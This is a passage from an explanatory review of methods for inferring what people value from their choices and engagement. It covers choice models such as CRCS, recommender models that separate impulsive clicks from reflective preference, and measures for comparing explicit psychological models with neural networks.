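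CRCS can't represent an effect like the one in the restaurant example, where the price of the options changes how much the diner cares about wine. De Peuter and colleagues therefore added LCL's adjustment to their surrogate and called the result LC-CRCS. They pass w + Am to the trained network in place of w, and learn A from human choices along with the other parameters.

### Predicting choices

De Peuter and colleagues compared the models on four datasets:

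- *Hotels:* people chose among three hotels described by price and average rating. The researchers who collected the data had designed the menus to produce attraction, compromise and similarity effects.
- *Voting districts:* people judged which of two American voting districts had the more compact shape. Six geometric measures described each district.
- *Cars:* people chose among six hypothetical cars that ran on alternative fuels.
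- *Rentals:* people ranked three properties by value for money, and De Peuter and colleagues treated the top one as the choice. This dataset has hundreds of responses per person, so they fitted a separate model to each participant.

They also tested a model in which people consider only the attributes that vary most among the options, from *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features* (2020), by Amanda Bower and Laura Balzano. The table gives the negative log-likelihood on choices held out from fitting (lower is better).

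| Model | Hotels | Voting districts | Cars | Rentals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 573 | 3432 | 7414 | 103,669 |
| Bower and Balzano | 573 | 3432 | 7416 | 103,711 |
| LCL | 553 | 3305 | 7290 | 100,683 |
| CRCS | 536 | 3371 | 7322 | 100,450 |
| LC-CRCS | 536 | 3276 | 7345 | 99,147 |

LC-CRCS predicted significantly better than the three older models on every dataset except cars, but the improvements were small. For voting districts, the average error per choice was 0.638 for Bradley-Terry and 0.610 for LC-CRCS, while guessing at random would give 0.693. These errors are roughly what a model would get by giving the district that the person picked a probability of 52.8% for Bradley-Terry and 54.3% for LC-CRCS.

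On the car data, LCL had the lowest error, though its lead over CRCS was not statistically significant. De Peuter and colleagues suspect they had too few menus to train the surrogate's first network. That network needs to learn from every kind of menu that could have produced a given impression. For hotels and districts, they could make new menus by sampling from a large list. But the car data expressed each price relative to the participant's income, and they didn't have enough information to generate realistic new menus, so they had to train on the menus in the original survey.

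### Predicting choices and recovering preferences

People in the district study had also ranked six large sets of districts, so De Peuter and colleagues could check the utilities they inferred from choices against these rankings. "Utility" here means how compact a district looks to people, so the check tests whether the method recovers people's judgements rather than their preferences. The mathematical problem is the same for both, because the underlying weights are hidden and only the choices are visible.

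They ranked the districts by their inferred utilities and measured agreement with the human rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The third column below gives the main results, for which De Peuter and colleagues regularised the parameters that govern noise and context effects in the last three models. The last column gives the results without this penalty.

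| Model | Prediction error | Tau | Tau without regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 3432 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Bower and Balzano | 3432 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| LCL | 3305 | 0.286 | -0.36 |
| CRCS | 3371 | 0.622 | -0.17 |
| LC-CRCS | 3276 | 0.525 | -0.04 |

LCL predicted choices better than CRCS, but the utilities it inferred were much less consistent with the rankings. LCL's tau of 0.286 means that its utilities put about 64% of pairs in the same order as the rankings, compared with 81% for CRCS. Someone who picked a model by its prediction error would have chosen LCL and got a worse estimate of what people consider compact.

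Part of the reason may be that LCL's adjustment can absorb real preferences. Consider two options with a single attribute, x1 and x2. The difference in their utilities under LCL is

(w + A(x1 + x2)/2)(x1 - x2) = w(x1 - x2) + (A/2)(x1² - x2²)

A person with no context effects and the curved utility wx + (A/2)x² would make exactly the same choices. Some context effects in LCL are therefore indistinguishable from a curved utility when a menu has only two options. If the utility of compactness is curved in this way, A could capture the curve and improve the predictions, but a ranking based only on w would leave it out.

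The district data may also make flexible models look better than they are. Bower and Balzano's version had 5,150 comparisons but only 94 distinct pairs of districts, so many people had judged the same pair. If De Peuter and colleagues' version was similar, most held-out choices involved pairs that the models had already trained on. A model could then predict well by learning how people tend to answer for those pairs, which wouldn't help it rank other districts.

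### What regularisation contributed

The prediction errors in the table come from models without regularisation, while the higher tau values come from models with it. De Peuter and colleagues don't report the prediction error of a regularised CRCS, so it is unclear whether one set of parameters could achieve both 3371 and 0.622. Without regularisation, Bradley-Terry made the worst predictions but agreed better with the rankings than LCL, CRCS or LC-CRCS did. This is even clearer evidence that a model can predict better yet recover people's judgements less well. It also shows that the psychological theory didn't recover those judgements by itself.

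De Peuter and colleagues suggest that the models struggled because participants had different ideas of compactness. The models assumed that everyone shared one set of weights, so other parameters had to account for any disagreement. For CRCS, the researchers used the theory to choose which one. They kept ε, the rate of errors in comparisons, close to zero because these comparisons produce the context effects, and set σ, the noise in people's calculations, to about 25 to account for the disagreement.

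This is an advantage of having parameters with psychological names, because nothing in an ordinary neural network corresponds to "people disagree about compactness". But the value of 25 is odd, because De Peuter and colleagues list a training distribution for the district surrogate in which σ is almost never above 6. Unless they trained another version for this test, the network was working far outside the range it was trained on, where it might no longer match the theory. The theory also implies that people whose calculations were this noisy would almost ignore them and rely on comparisons, which is different from many people each having a clear but different idea of compactness. Fitting separate weights for different people would address the disagreement directly, and De Peuter and colleagues propose a version of this for future work.

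They also tuned the regularisation on one of the six human rankings and then included that ranking in the final average. This probably raised the results for all three regularised models, though it is hard to say by how much.

The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. De Peuter and colleagues report that CRCS and LC-CRCS agreed with the rankings significantly better than the older models did (p < 0.001). They describe this as a Wilcoxon test across the six sets, but with six pairs the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/64, or about 0.03. They fitted each model from 25 starting points, and counting every restart separately would give 150 pairs and allow a much smaller p-value, but they don't say whether they did this. Restarts only show how much the result depends on the optimiser, so they can't replace rankings from more people. The difference between CRCS and LC-CRCS was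 not significant, so there is no good evidence that the context adjustment made the inferred utilities worse.

The rankings are an imperfect standard too. Bower and Balzano found 20 pairs of districts in both the rankings and the two-way comparisons. In four of them, the district that people usually ranked higher usually lost the direct comparison. People may consider different features when comparing two districts than when ordering a long list. Bower and Balzano's model, which builds on this idea, agreed with the rankings better than a plain Bradley-Terry model on six of seven test sets. So at least one context model besides CRCS has done well on these data, although it did only slightly better than Bradley-Terry in De Peuter and colleagues' comparison.

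### Choosing what to ask

A built-in theory should be most useful when an assistant has only a few answers from each user, which is usually the case. De Peuter and colleagues simulated this with the rental data. For each of 75 participants, a program repeatedly picked the question predicted to be most informative and looked up the participant's answer. After every question, from the first to the 25th, CRCS and LC-CRCS predicted the participant's other choices significantly better than the older models did. LCL fell much further behind than it had with all the data, because it had to learn context effects that CRCS already contained.

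This is good evidence from real people about prediction with little data. The study could also have tested how well the models recover the correct weights. These were known because the experiment defined value as the difference between a property's rent and what the participant had earlier said it was worth. De Peuter and colleagues report how well the models predicted choices, but not how close the inferred weights came to the correct ones.

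The surrogate was also still slow. Running the 25 questions for one participant took about 20 hours with CRCS and 40 hours with LC-CRCS, compared with 8 seconds for Bradley-Terry. Much of this time probably went into evaluating every unused question under up to five million parameter combinations. A real user wouldn't wait that long, though a less thorough search could be much faster.

Three further studies used simulated users with known utilities. In two, a program learned how a designer balanced competing goals when designing a drainage network or the front of a car for crash safety. It usually made good recommendations after about ten questions. In the third, it learned a chemist's preferences among ways of synthesising a molecule. Its top suggestions suited the chemist better than those of a standard planner, which had no information about these preferences. CRCS generated all the users'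 answers, so the model used for inference was correct by construction. The studies show that about ten answers can reveal a user's weights if the theory is right, but they can't show how well the method works for users who don't fit the theory.

CRCS also works only with menus of a fixed size. A surrogate trained on menus of three hotels can't handle menus of four, so a shopping assistant would need several surrogates or a different design. De Peuter and colleagues suggest using the model to fine-tune language models, but note that it doesn't model how people read and interpret the answers they compare. For example, two long answers to a medical question don't come with a short list of attributes, and a rater may misunderstand one of the answers.

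### Faster inference for other psychological models

CRCS calculates choice probabilities faster, but an optimiser or a search still has to find the parameters for each new person. Amortised inference removes most of that work. *Testing and Improving the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference for Cognitive Models* (2024) describes the usual method. Researchers simulate many datasets from known parameters and use them to train two networks. One learns to compress each dataset into a short summary, and the other learns to turn that summary into a probability distribution over the parameters. After training, the networks can estimate a new person's parameters almost immediately.

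*Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) applies this to choosing which situations to test people in. To find the situation that would reveal the most about a person, a program has to work out what it would infer from many possible results in many situations. The paper replaces each of these inferences with a single pass through a network, trained to match the results of exact calculations on simulated data. The 20-hour question selection in the rental study is slow for the same reason, so a similar network might make it practical.

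Each of these networks usually works for only one psychological model and must be retrained if one of the model's assumptions changes. *CogFormer* (2026) trains one network to cover many models with a similar structure, and *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) develops a second version for models of decision-making. Using one network for many models could help researchers compare rival theories of the same choices, for example by checking whether someone's inferred tastes change when the model leaves out attribute comparisons. It might also avoid the restriction to fixed menu sizes.

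A network trained to reproduce a psychological model also reproduces the model's errors. Howes and colleagues' model predicts that people will avoid an option if they have just seen a better version of it that turned out to be unavailable. One study of gambles found this, but two experiments with consumer products mostly found the opposite or no clear effect. Of the 262 people analyzed individually in one of those experiments, 27 behaved as the model predicts, 79 did the reverse, and 156 showed little consistent effect. A network trained on this model could therefore misjudge what many customers want at an online shop that often lists sold-out products.

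## Separating what users value from what they click

The models so far mostly explain single choices from a short menu. A recommender system decides which videos or posts a person sees next. Its operator instead has long records of clicks, viewing times and replies, together called engagement, but very few statements from users about what they were glad to have seen. Several researchers have built explicit psychological models to infer what users value from their engagement. Each model needs an assumption about how impulsive behaviour shows up in the records, and the values it infers depend heavily on that assumption.

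### An impulsive and a deliberate system

Three of the four researchers behind the smart pantry example also built a model of people scrolling through content. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, treat a user as two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model takes its wishes to be the person's actual preferences, so "preference" here means something close to preference on reflection. Four numbers describe the situation:

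- v is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is what system 2 would get from spending the same time elsewhere.
- q, the "span", is the chance after each item that system 2 still wants more. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it.
- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item appeals to system 1.

After each item, system 1 reacts first. If the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise system 2 decides, and the user leaves if system 2 has had enough. System 2 also decides whether to open the app. The user opens it only if the whole visit, including the part system 1 will control, seems better to system 2 than the alternative.

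Suppose Maya opens a video app where each video is worth 4 to her and the same time elsewhere is worth 1. One evening she wants to watch five videos, which would give her a net utility of 5 × 3 = 15. But the fifth, sixth and seventh all appeal to system 1, so she watches eight. The last three give her no value and each takes time worth 1, so her net utility falls to 12, but the app's records show only that the session was longer.

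Averaged over many visits, the model gives

expected utility = (v - W)/(1 - q) - pW/(1 - p)

expected session length = 1/(1 - q) + p/(1 - p)

With q = 0.8, Maya wants five videos on average. The table shows what happens as the company makes its videos more moreish but no more valuable:

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted videos | Session length | Utility of a visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 15 |
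| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 14 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 19 | 24 if she came | -4 if she came |

In the last row, Maya does better by staying away, so she stops opening the app. The company sees sessions grow from 5 videos to 14 and then stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey" and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often among the platform's heaviest users.

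Moreish content isn't always bad for people, because the videos that appeal to system 1 may also be the ones system 2 enjoys. If v rose from 4 towards 5 as p rose from 0 towards 1, Maya's utility would increase until p reached about 0.55 and then fall, while her sessions would keep getting longer until p reached about 0.95. Engagement can also be a poor measure of value when users aren't acting on impulse. A series of instructional videos may hold people's attention longer than one short video that answers their question, but be worth less to them.

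Even perfect records of session length can't separate the two systems, because swapping p and q in this model leaves the probability of every session length unchanged. With q = 0.8 and p = 0.5, Maya watches six videos on average, wants five of them, and gets a utility of 14. With q = 0.5 and p = 0.8, she also watches six on average, but wants only two and gets a utility of 2.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking people how long they wanted to stay. If Maya wanted to watch five videos and watched nine, the four extra imply p/(1 - p) = 4, so p = 0.8. A company could also survey users about their satisfaction after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises at first and then falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Neither survey gives a good target to optimise directly, because someone who never opens the app has no regrets about it.

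The model also assumes that system 2 correctly foresees how much a visit will be worth, so a visit in the model always has positive expected utility. A real user might open the app every night expecting to watch five videos, watch twenty-four, and make the same mistake the next night. That person might never give the warning of a sudden exit.

### Automatic behaviour on Facebook

If impulsive behaviour distorts what an algorithm learns, the distortion should be larger where people think less before acting. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* by auditing two Facebook algorithms in the United States and India. News Feed ranks friends' posts, which people tend to scroll through and react to fairly automatically. People You May Know suggests new friends, and people usually think a little more before adding one.

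They found bias in News Feed against people outside the user's own racial or religious group. For example, white users were less likely to be shown posts by their Black friends, and Muslim users were less likely to be shown posts by their Hindu friends. They detected no such bias in People You May Know. This pattern fits the idea that snap reactions reflect prejudices people would not endorse on reflection, and that an algorithm trained on those reactions repeats them.

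Automatic behaviour may not explain the whole difference in bias between the two algorithms, because one ranks posts by people the user already knows and the other suggests people they might want to know. Agan and colleagues also ran a laboratory experiment, in which more automatic behaviour again seemed to produce more biased algorithms. Together, the results are decent evidence that how people chose matters as well as what they chose, but they don't provide a way to correct the value inferred from any particular click.

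### Anchoring value to one button

Platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) therefore looked for a substitute for surveys in Twitter's records. Users could press "See less often" on a notification about a tweet, and the researchers assumed that nobody presses this on a notification they value. They use the term "anchor variable" for a behaviour with a known link to value.

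The rest of the model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of arrows between variables, with probabilities for how each variable depends on those that point to it. Whether the user valued the notification is a hidden yes-or-no variable, with arrows to nearly every behaviour. Other arrows link behaviours to each other, because a user has to open or click a notification before replying to the tweet. The Bayesian network doesn't use a neural network, but it outputs the probability that a user valued a notification, which could replace the engagement score that a neural recommender is trained to maximise.

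An example with made-up numbers shows how the anchor helps. Suppose people value 70% of the notifications they click, and they linger for more than 12 seconds on 25% of all clicked notifications. When they click one and then press "See less often", they linger on only 4%. We assume they valued none of these, so we use 4% as the linger rate for all clicked notifications they don't value. Those make up 30% of clicks, so they contribute 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 of the 25 percentage points. The other 23.8 points come from valued notifications, so the probability that someone who clicks and lingers valued the notification is 23.8/25, or about 95%.

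The 70% in this example must also be estimated. Milli and colleagues compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. If users click 6% of the random notifications and 10% of the chosen ones, the click rate must be 6% for unvalued notifications and 14% for valued ones. The probability that a user values a chosen notification they clicked is then 14/(14 + 6) = 70%. But if users actually valued a fifth of the random notifications, the same data would imply click rates of 3.3% and 16.7%, and the probability would be 83%. Milli and colleagues call this step a heuristic that needs care, since an algorithm built to get clicks may get more of them without providing more value.

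"From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value" fitted its model to three days of Twitter notifications from millions of users. In an earlier version, pressing the "See less often" button depended only on whether the user valued the notification and whether they had seen it in the app's notifications tab. But people were more likely to press the button after clicking or opening a notification, probably because they needed to see the tweet before judging it, so a later version added arrows from those two behaviours to the button press. The table gives the probability that a user valued a notification given one behaviour, assuming a probability of 0.5 before any behaviour was observed.

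| Behaviour | Without the added arrows | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked the notification | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Lingered over 12 seconds | 0.25 | 0.95 |

Adding the arrows changed lingering on a tweet from evidence against valuing it to strong evidence for valuing it. The corrected model also sensibly treated a long time in the app as better evidence of value when the notification had brought the user there (0.91) than when they were already in the app and clicked it (0.64).

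Milli and colleagues judged the model by whether its inferences were plausible, for instance whether it counted a retweet for more than a click. They had added the arrows after an earlier version gave implausible answers, so the plausibility of the final version is weak evidence that it measures value. They recommend comparing its output with surveys about what users value, but didn't do so in this study.

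The anchor could fail even if everyone who presses the button means it. The calculation assumes that they otherwise behave like everyone else who didn't value a notification. If mildly bored people press the button and leave, while furious people stay and argue, the model would learn that unvalued tweets rarely get replies and count the angry replies as signs of value. Milli and colleagues give an angry reply as an example of engagement without value, yet their model gives a reply a 93% chance of indicating value. That figure may be right for notifications on average, but the anchor can't confirm it.

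### Return visits as evidence

A different approach ignores what people do during a session and looks at when they come back. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, assume that moreish content may bring someone back soon, but that its effect fades quickly, while useful content gives people a reason to return for longer. They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events. (Seismologists use such models for aftershocks.) The rate of visits at time t is

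λ(t) = μ + sum over past visits s of [ a₁(s) β₁ exp(-β₁(t - s)) + a₂(s) β₂ exp(-β₂(t - s)) ]

Here μ is the user's baseline rate of visits. On average, the session at time s triggers a₁(s) extra visits through moreishness and a₂(s) through utility. The rates β₁ and β₂ set how fast these two effects fade, with β₁ larger than β₂. The values of a₁(s) and a₂(s) depend on how well the session's content matches two lists of numbers for the user, one describing what they find moreish and the other what they find useful. The content has its own list of numbers, learned from data such as sound, images and past engagement.

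Consider two sessions that each trigger half an extra visit on average. The first is mostly moreish (a₁ = 0.4, a₂ = 0.1) and the second mostly useful (a₁ = 0.1, a₂ = 0.4). With β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, as in most of the paper's experiments, and time measured in days, they raise the rate of visits by these amounts:

| | Immediately | After 1 day | After 2 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly moreish session | 1.70 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
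| Mostly useful session | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

The timing of return visits distinguishes the sessions, although the number of visits would not. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the timing identifies both lists of numbers for the user. The proof requires that β₁ and β₂ differ, that the content is sufficiently varied, that the content on offer stays the same for at least one stretch of time, and that it doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Many real recommenders would break the last condition, because they change what they show in response to recent visits.

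The proof shows that the data contain a fast effect and a slow one. Calling the slow effect "utility" is a psychological assumption that data about visits can't test. A person with a long-standing compulsion to check an app may keep returning for months without getting anything from it, and the model would assign the app high utility. Agarwal and colleagues say that they don't model long-term addiction. The model could also underestimate the utility of a housing site, because someone who finds a flat there has got what they wanted and may not return for years. Agarwal and colleagues support their assumption with studies in which utility and long-term retention were positively correlated. They expect the method to be a better guide than engagement, even if the model is only roughly right.

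A session in this model can raise the rate of visits but never lower it, so even after a terrible evening on the app, Maya's rate doesn't fall below her basic rate μ. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) uses a different model, in which good recommendations make people visit more often but heavy use depletes their interest. In that model, a drop in visits may just mean that someone has had a lot of good content lately. The same gap between visits could therefore have a different explanation in each model.

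Agarwal and colleagues tested their method only on simulated users who behaved exactly as the model assumes. The estimates improved with more data and with a larger gap between β₁ and β₂. When β₁ and β₂ were equal, the method couldn't separate what users found useful from what they found moreish. With β₁ well above β₂, recommending items by their estimated utility achieved the highest utility possible in the simulation. Recommending by a mixture of utility and moreishness, a proxy for engagement, achieved about half that utility when utility and moreishness conflicted even slightly.

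These tests also used far more data than any real person could supply. In the test that varied β₁, each estimate came from 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that many sessions. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling the records of similar users. This seems unavoidable, but the estimates would then describe a group and might miss what is useful to a particular member.

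### Ratings and choices

Many platforms also ask people to rate what they have watched. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, assume that people think more carefully when rating something than when choosing it. In their model, each item has an enrichment u, which is its value to the person, and a temptation t, which is its immediate appeal. Choices and ratings mix the two in different proportions:

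choice score = c × u + (1 - c) × t

rating score = f × u + (1 - f) × t, with f greater than c

Suppose enrichment has a weight of c = 0.4 in a person's choices and f = 0.8 in their ratings, and temptation has the remaining weight in each. A documentary with an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2 has a choice score of 4.4 and a rating score of 6.8. An action film with an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 9 scores 7.0 and 5.0. The person picks the action film but would rate the documentary higher. The gap between a film's two scores shows how tempting it is relative to how enriching it is.

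The obvious next step would be to recommend the documentary, but one of the researchers had an experience that suggests otherwise. Their first order from Netflix, when it still sent DVDs by post, was *Lawrence of Arabia*, and they returned it four months later unwatched. Anwar and colleagues therefore maximise the enrichment of what people actually consume, which depends on what else they could be doing:

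| What else the person could do | Its choice score | If the documentary is on offer | If the action film is on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll on their phone (u = 1, t = 8) | 5.2 | Scrolls, gets 1 | Watches the film, gets 4 |
| Study for an exam (u = 10, t = 3) | 5.8 | Studies, gets 10 | Watches the film, gets 4 |

The action film is the better recommendation for someone who would otherwise scroll, but a bad one for a student before an exam. A platform with data on the student's situation would do best to recommend nothing tempting.

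In simulations and on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, this method outperformed recommenders that ignored temptation and ones that considered only enrichment. However, it assumes that ratings match what people prefer on reflection more closely than their choices do. People may rate a film highly because they think they ought to admire it, just as the embarrassed crisps eater said no when they meant yes, and collecting more film ratings wouldn't reveal this mistake.

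Changing what people see and then asking them about it would give better evidence. Anwar and colleagues describe a Twitter study, led by Smitha Milli, that did this. Users reported fewer negative emotions and more satisfaction with political tweets selected by their stated preferences than with tweets selected by engagement. The engagement-based selection also contained more antisocial content. These results support the claim that engagement and stated preference differ on a real platform. The study doesn't test whether stated preferences can be inferred from an anchor, a return visit or a film rating without asking users.

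### When recommendations change preferences

All the methods above treat a user's tastes as fixed while the data are collected. But recommendations may change those tastes, and psychologists have described several ways this could happen. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three of these into equations for recommender systems. It represents a person's preferences and each piece of content as lists of numbers, and the person's rating is high when the two lists match well.

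Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. In one experiment, people saw pictures of invented products, and each additional showing raised their rating of the product's proportions by about 0.2 points on a 7-point scale. When the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the increase was only 0.03. Curmei and colleagues model the effect by moving a person's preferences π a fixed fraction γ of the way towards the content v that they see:

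new π = π + γ(v - π)

If someone's taste for sport starts at 0, sports videos are at 1, and γ is 0.1, the first video moves their taste to 0.1, the second to 0.19 and the tenth to 0.65.

Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat what has been rewarding. In this model, preferences move towards content that turns out better than the person expected and away from content that turns out worse. A mediocre match could therefore win over someone who expected to be bored and put off someone who expected a classic. Curmei and colleagues admit that this is their least direct translation of psychology into a model. Much of the evidence comes from animals, and the theory describes changes in behaviour, whereas they assume that preferences change too.

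Hedonic adaptation is the tendency for pleasure to return to its usual level. In one study, people's happiness with a sticker they had chosen fell by 4.5 points on a 100-point scale over three days. In another, people's enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between the ten-second and one-minute marks. In the model, a person's rating of content drifts back to a baseline, whatever the system recommends.

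These effects explain the same record differently. Suppose an app keeps recommending sport to someone who had shown no interest in it, and their ratings of it rise over a month. Under mere exposure, the recommendations created the taste. Under operant conditioning, the videos were better than the person expected. Under hedonic adaptation, the rise will fade. Under a model with fixed preferences, the person had liked sport all along and the app finally discovered it. The company would choose what to show next month differently in each case, and only the fixed-preference explanation lets it assume that its recommendations had no influence.

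Curmei and colleagues tested their equations only in simulations, and say the models need checking against real data before anyone deploys them. Simulation can still rule out some bad models, such as those in which a user ends up consuming a single type of content almost all the time, which they consider implausible. They also use an example to argue that measures of engagement and diversity may fail to identify a good recommender when preferences change. Most of the experiments on adaptation lasted seconds or minutes, so we can only guess how these effects add up over years of daily use.

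### A model of memory as a recommender

People also choose things because they come to mind, which is the starting point for Innerebner, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Personalization Using Declarative and Procedural Memory Modules of the Cognitive Architecture*. They build on ACT-R, a general computer model of human thought that psychologists have developed over several decades. One part of ACT-R gives every memory an activation, which measures how easily a person can retrieve it. Leaving aside the current context, the activation of a song is

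B = ln(sum over past plays of t^(-d))

where t is the time since each play and d sets how fast memories fade. With d = 0.5, a song that someone played 1, 4 and 9 hours ago has an activation of ln(1 + 0.5 + 0.33) = 0.61. A song they played ten times about 100 hours ago has an activation of ln(10 × 0.1) = 0. A recommender based on activation alone would suggest the first song. The full formula also adds a term for how closely the song is linked to what the person is doing now.

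Earlier recommenders have used this part of ACT-R. Innerebner and colleagues propose adding its other main part, a set of "if-then" rules. For example, a rule might raise a song's activation in the morning if the person often plays it then. If that rule adds 0.8, the older song ranks above the newer one in the morning. The researchers plan to find such rules automatically by searching listening histories for sequences and regular habits. The proposed model is a hybrid that combines a fixed theory of memory with rules learned from data, but it has no neural network. It could explain a recommendation using the rule behind it, for example "because you like to listen to it in the morning".

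The proposal has no working system or results yet, although the memory formula has a long record in psychology. The formula's parameters have clear meanings, but none represents how much the listener values a song. A song can have a high activation because the listener loves it, because a shop played it all week, or because the recommender kept suggesting it. In the last case, each suggestion the person accepts raises the song's activation and makes the next suggestion more likely. The explanation about mornings has the same limitation, because the rule records that the person plays the song in the morning, and "you like to" is inferred from that habit.

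## Using a network to find what an explicit model leaves out

The explicit models described so far are simple and surely leave out some of what people do. Training a neural network on the same behaviour can help researchers find out how much. If the network predicts much better than the explicit model, the behaviour contains a pattern that the model misses, and researchers can try to add a term for it. If the network predicts no better, a new equation with the same inputs probably won't improve the predictions.

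### How much of the achievable accuracy a model reaches

A model can predict badly for two reasons, as Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*. It may miss a pattern in the data, such as people treating losses differently from gains, which a better equation can fix. Or its inputs may lack information needed for the prediction, and fixing that requires new measurements. For example, if people value the same lottery differently depending on its wording, no model that uses only the prizes and probabilities can predict every valuation.

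Completeness separates these two kinds of error. It compares a model with a naive guess and with the best prediction that anyone could make from the same inputs:

completeness = (naive error - model error) / (naive error - best achievable error)

Suppose a model has to predict which of two options each person picks, and about 89% of people agree on each pair. Always giving both options a 50% chance produces a squared error of 0.25 on every choice. Giving the majority option an 89% chance still produces an average error of 0.89 × 0.11, or about 0.10, because it doesn't predict which people will be in the minority. If a psychological model has an error of 0.12, its completeness is (0.25 - 0.12)/(0.25 - 0.10), or 87%. Its error is almost half that of the 50% prediction, but only 0.02 of it is avoidable.

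The best achievable error, which is the noise ceiling expressed as an error, depends on the inputs. Adding information about each person might make the minority predictable and lower this error below 0.10.

When many people answer each question, researchers can estimate this limit with a lookup table. For each pair of options, the table predicts that people will choose each one as often as people did before. This rarely works outside the laboratory because the same situation seldom occurs often enough, so researchers use a flexible network's error instead. If the network also misses something the explicit model leaves out, the explicit model will look more complete than it is.

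By this measure, some economic models are already very good. Liang lists several studies in which they were nearly as accurate as machine learning, including studies of how people value lotteries with two or three outcomes and how often they cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Larger datasets might still reveal patterns that both kinds of model missed.

Completeness measures only how well a model predicts. In the crisps example, all four combinations of liking and temptation reproduced the observed choices exactly, so all four are 100% complete. A network therefore can't find an omission that doesn't affect the predictions.

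### Whether a theory could have fitted anything

A high completeness score is less impressive if the theory would have fitted almost any behaviour. Liang gives the example of a theory of how people value lotteries. The sure payment that a person considers as good as a lottery is

(sum of p_i × z_i^α)^(1/α)

where p_i is the probability of prize z_i and α describes the person's attitude to risk. Someone who values a 50% chance of $100 at $25 must have an α of 0.5, since (0.5 × 10)² = 25. The theory then implies that they value a 1% chance of $100 at one cent. If they would actually pay $2 for it, no value of α fits both answers. A theory that also lets people exaggerate small probabilities could fit both, but it would fit many other pairs of answers too.

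Restrictiveness measures this difference. Researchers invent many datasets that obey only some basic rules, such as a larger prize never making a lottery worse, and fit the theory to each one. Then

restrictiveness = average error of the theory / average error of a naive guess

If the naive error is 0.20 and the theory's error is 0.16, restrictiveness is 0.8, so the theory fits most invented behaviour badly. If the theory's error is 0.05, restrictiveness is 0.25, and a good fit to real people is weak evidence for the theory. Counting parameters is a poor substitute for this test. Drew Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Annie Liang, who proposed the measure, found that some economic models with only a few parameters are very flexible.

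### Loosening a theory of risky choice

Peterson and colleagues used networks to find out which assumptions about risky choice cost the most accuracy. They trained them on the choices13k data, with about 13,000 pairs of gambles, and made each network obey a weaker theory than the last:

| Theory | How the network could value a gamble | What it learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Probability times utility, added up | A utility curve for money |
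| Prospect theory | Distorted probability times utility, added up | A utility curve and a probability curve |
| Separate values | Any function of that gamble's prizes and probabilities | The whole function |
| No constraint | Any function of both gambles together | The whole function |

In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026), the networks learned the S-shaped utility curve already known from prospect theory, in which each further dollar won or lost matters less than the one before. But the data also contained regularities that all 21 existing theories in the comparison had missed. Accuracy rose when the network could distort probabilities, and it rose considerably again when the value of one gamble could depend on the other.

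Peterson and colleagues then built a readable model that performed nearly as well as the unconstrained network. Their "mixture of theories" has two utility curves and two probability curves, and a small network takes both gambles as input and sets the weight of each curve. For example, a 10% chance might count as 10% on one probability curve and 25% on the other. If the network weights these curves 80% and 20% for one pair of gambles, the chance counts as 13%. If it weights them 30% and 70% for another pair, the same chance counts as 20.5%.

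A reader can plot these four curves, but the network that mixes them is still hard to interpret. The model also complicates preference inference because it no longer assigns a single utility to a dollar. The choices fit two explanations. People may value money differently depending on what else is on offer, or they may value it the same way throughout but compare gambles differently when, for example, one is obviously better.

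The unconstrained network had not reached the noise ceiling either, since BEAST-GB later did better on most of the same tasks. Treating that network as the best achievable model would therefore overstate each theory's completeness.

### From a gap to a missing term

A completeness score measures how much a theory misses but doesn't identify what it misses. Inspecting the choices the theory predicts worst may not reveal this, because many of those errors are just noise. Suppose a theory predicts that half of people will pick option B, and 14 out of 20 do. Even if the theory is right, a result at least this far from half will occur by chance about 12% of the time, or for about 1,500 of 13,000 pairs.

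In 2020, Mayank Agrawal and colleagues proposed a solution called scientific regret minimisation, which compares the theory with a network's predictions instead of with the raw choices. If a network that has learned from thousands of other pairs also predicts 70%, the gap is probably real and worth explaining.

Oh and Gobet describe a study of four-in-a-row in which Ionatan Kuperwajs and colleagues trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players, then compared them with a model in which players search ahead using simple rules. This exposed systematic errors in the model that the raw moves alone did not. Few preference datasets are nearly this large, and a network trained on too little data would miss the same patterns as the explicit model.

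### Replacing one part of a learning model
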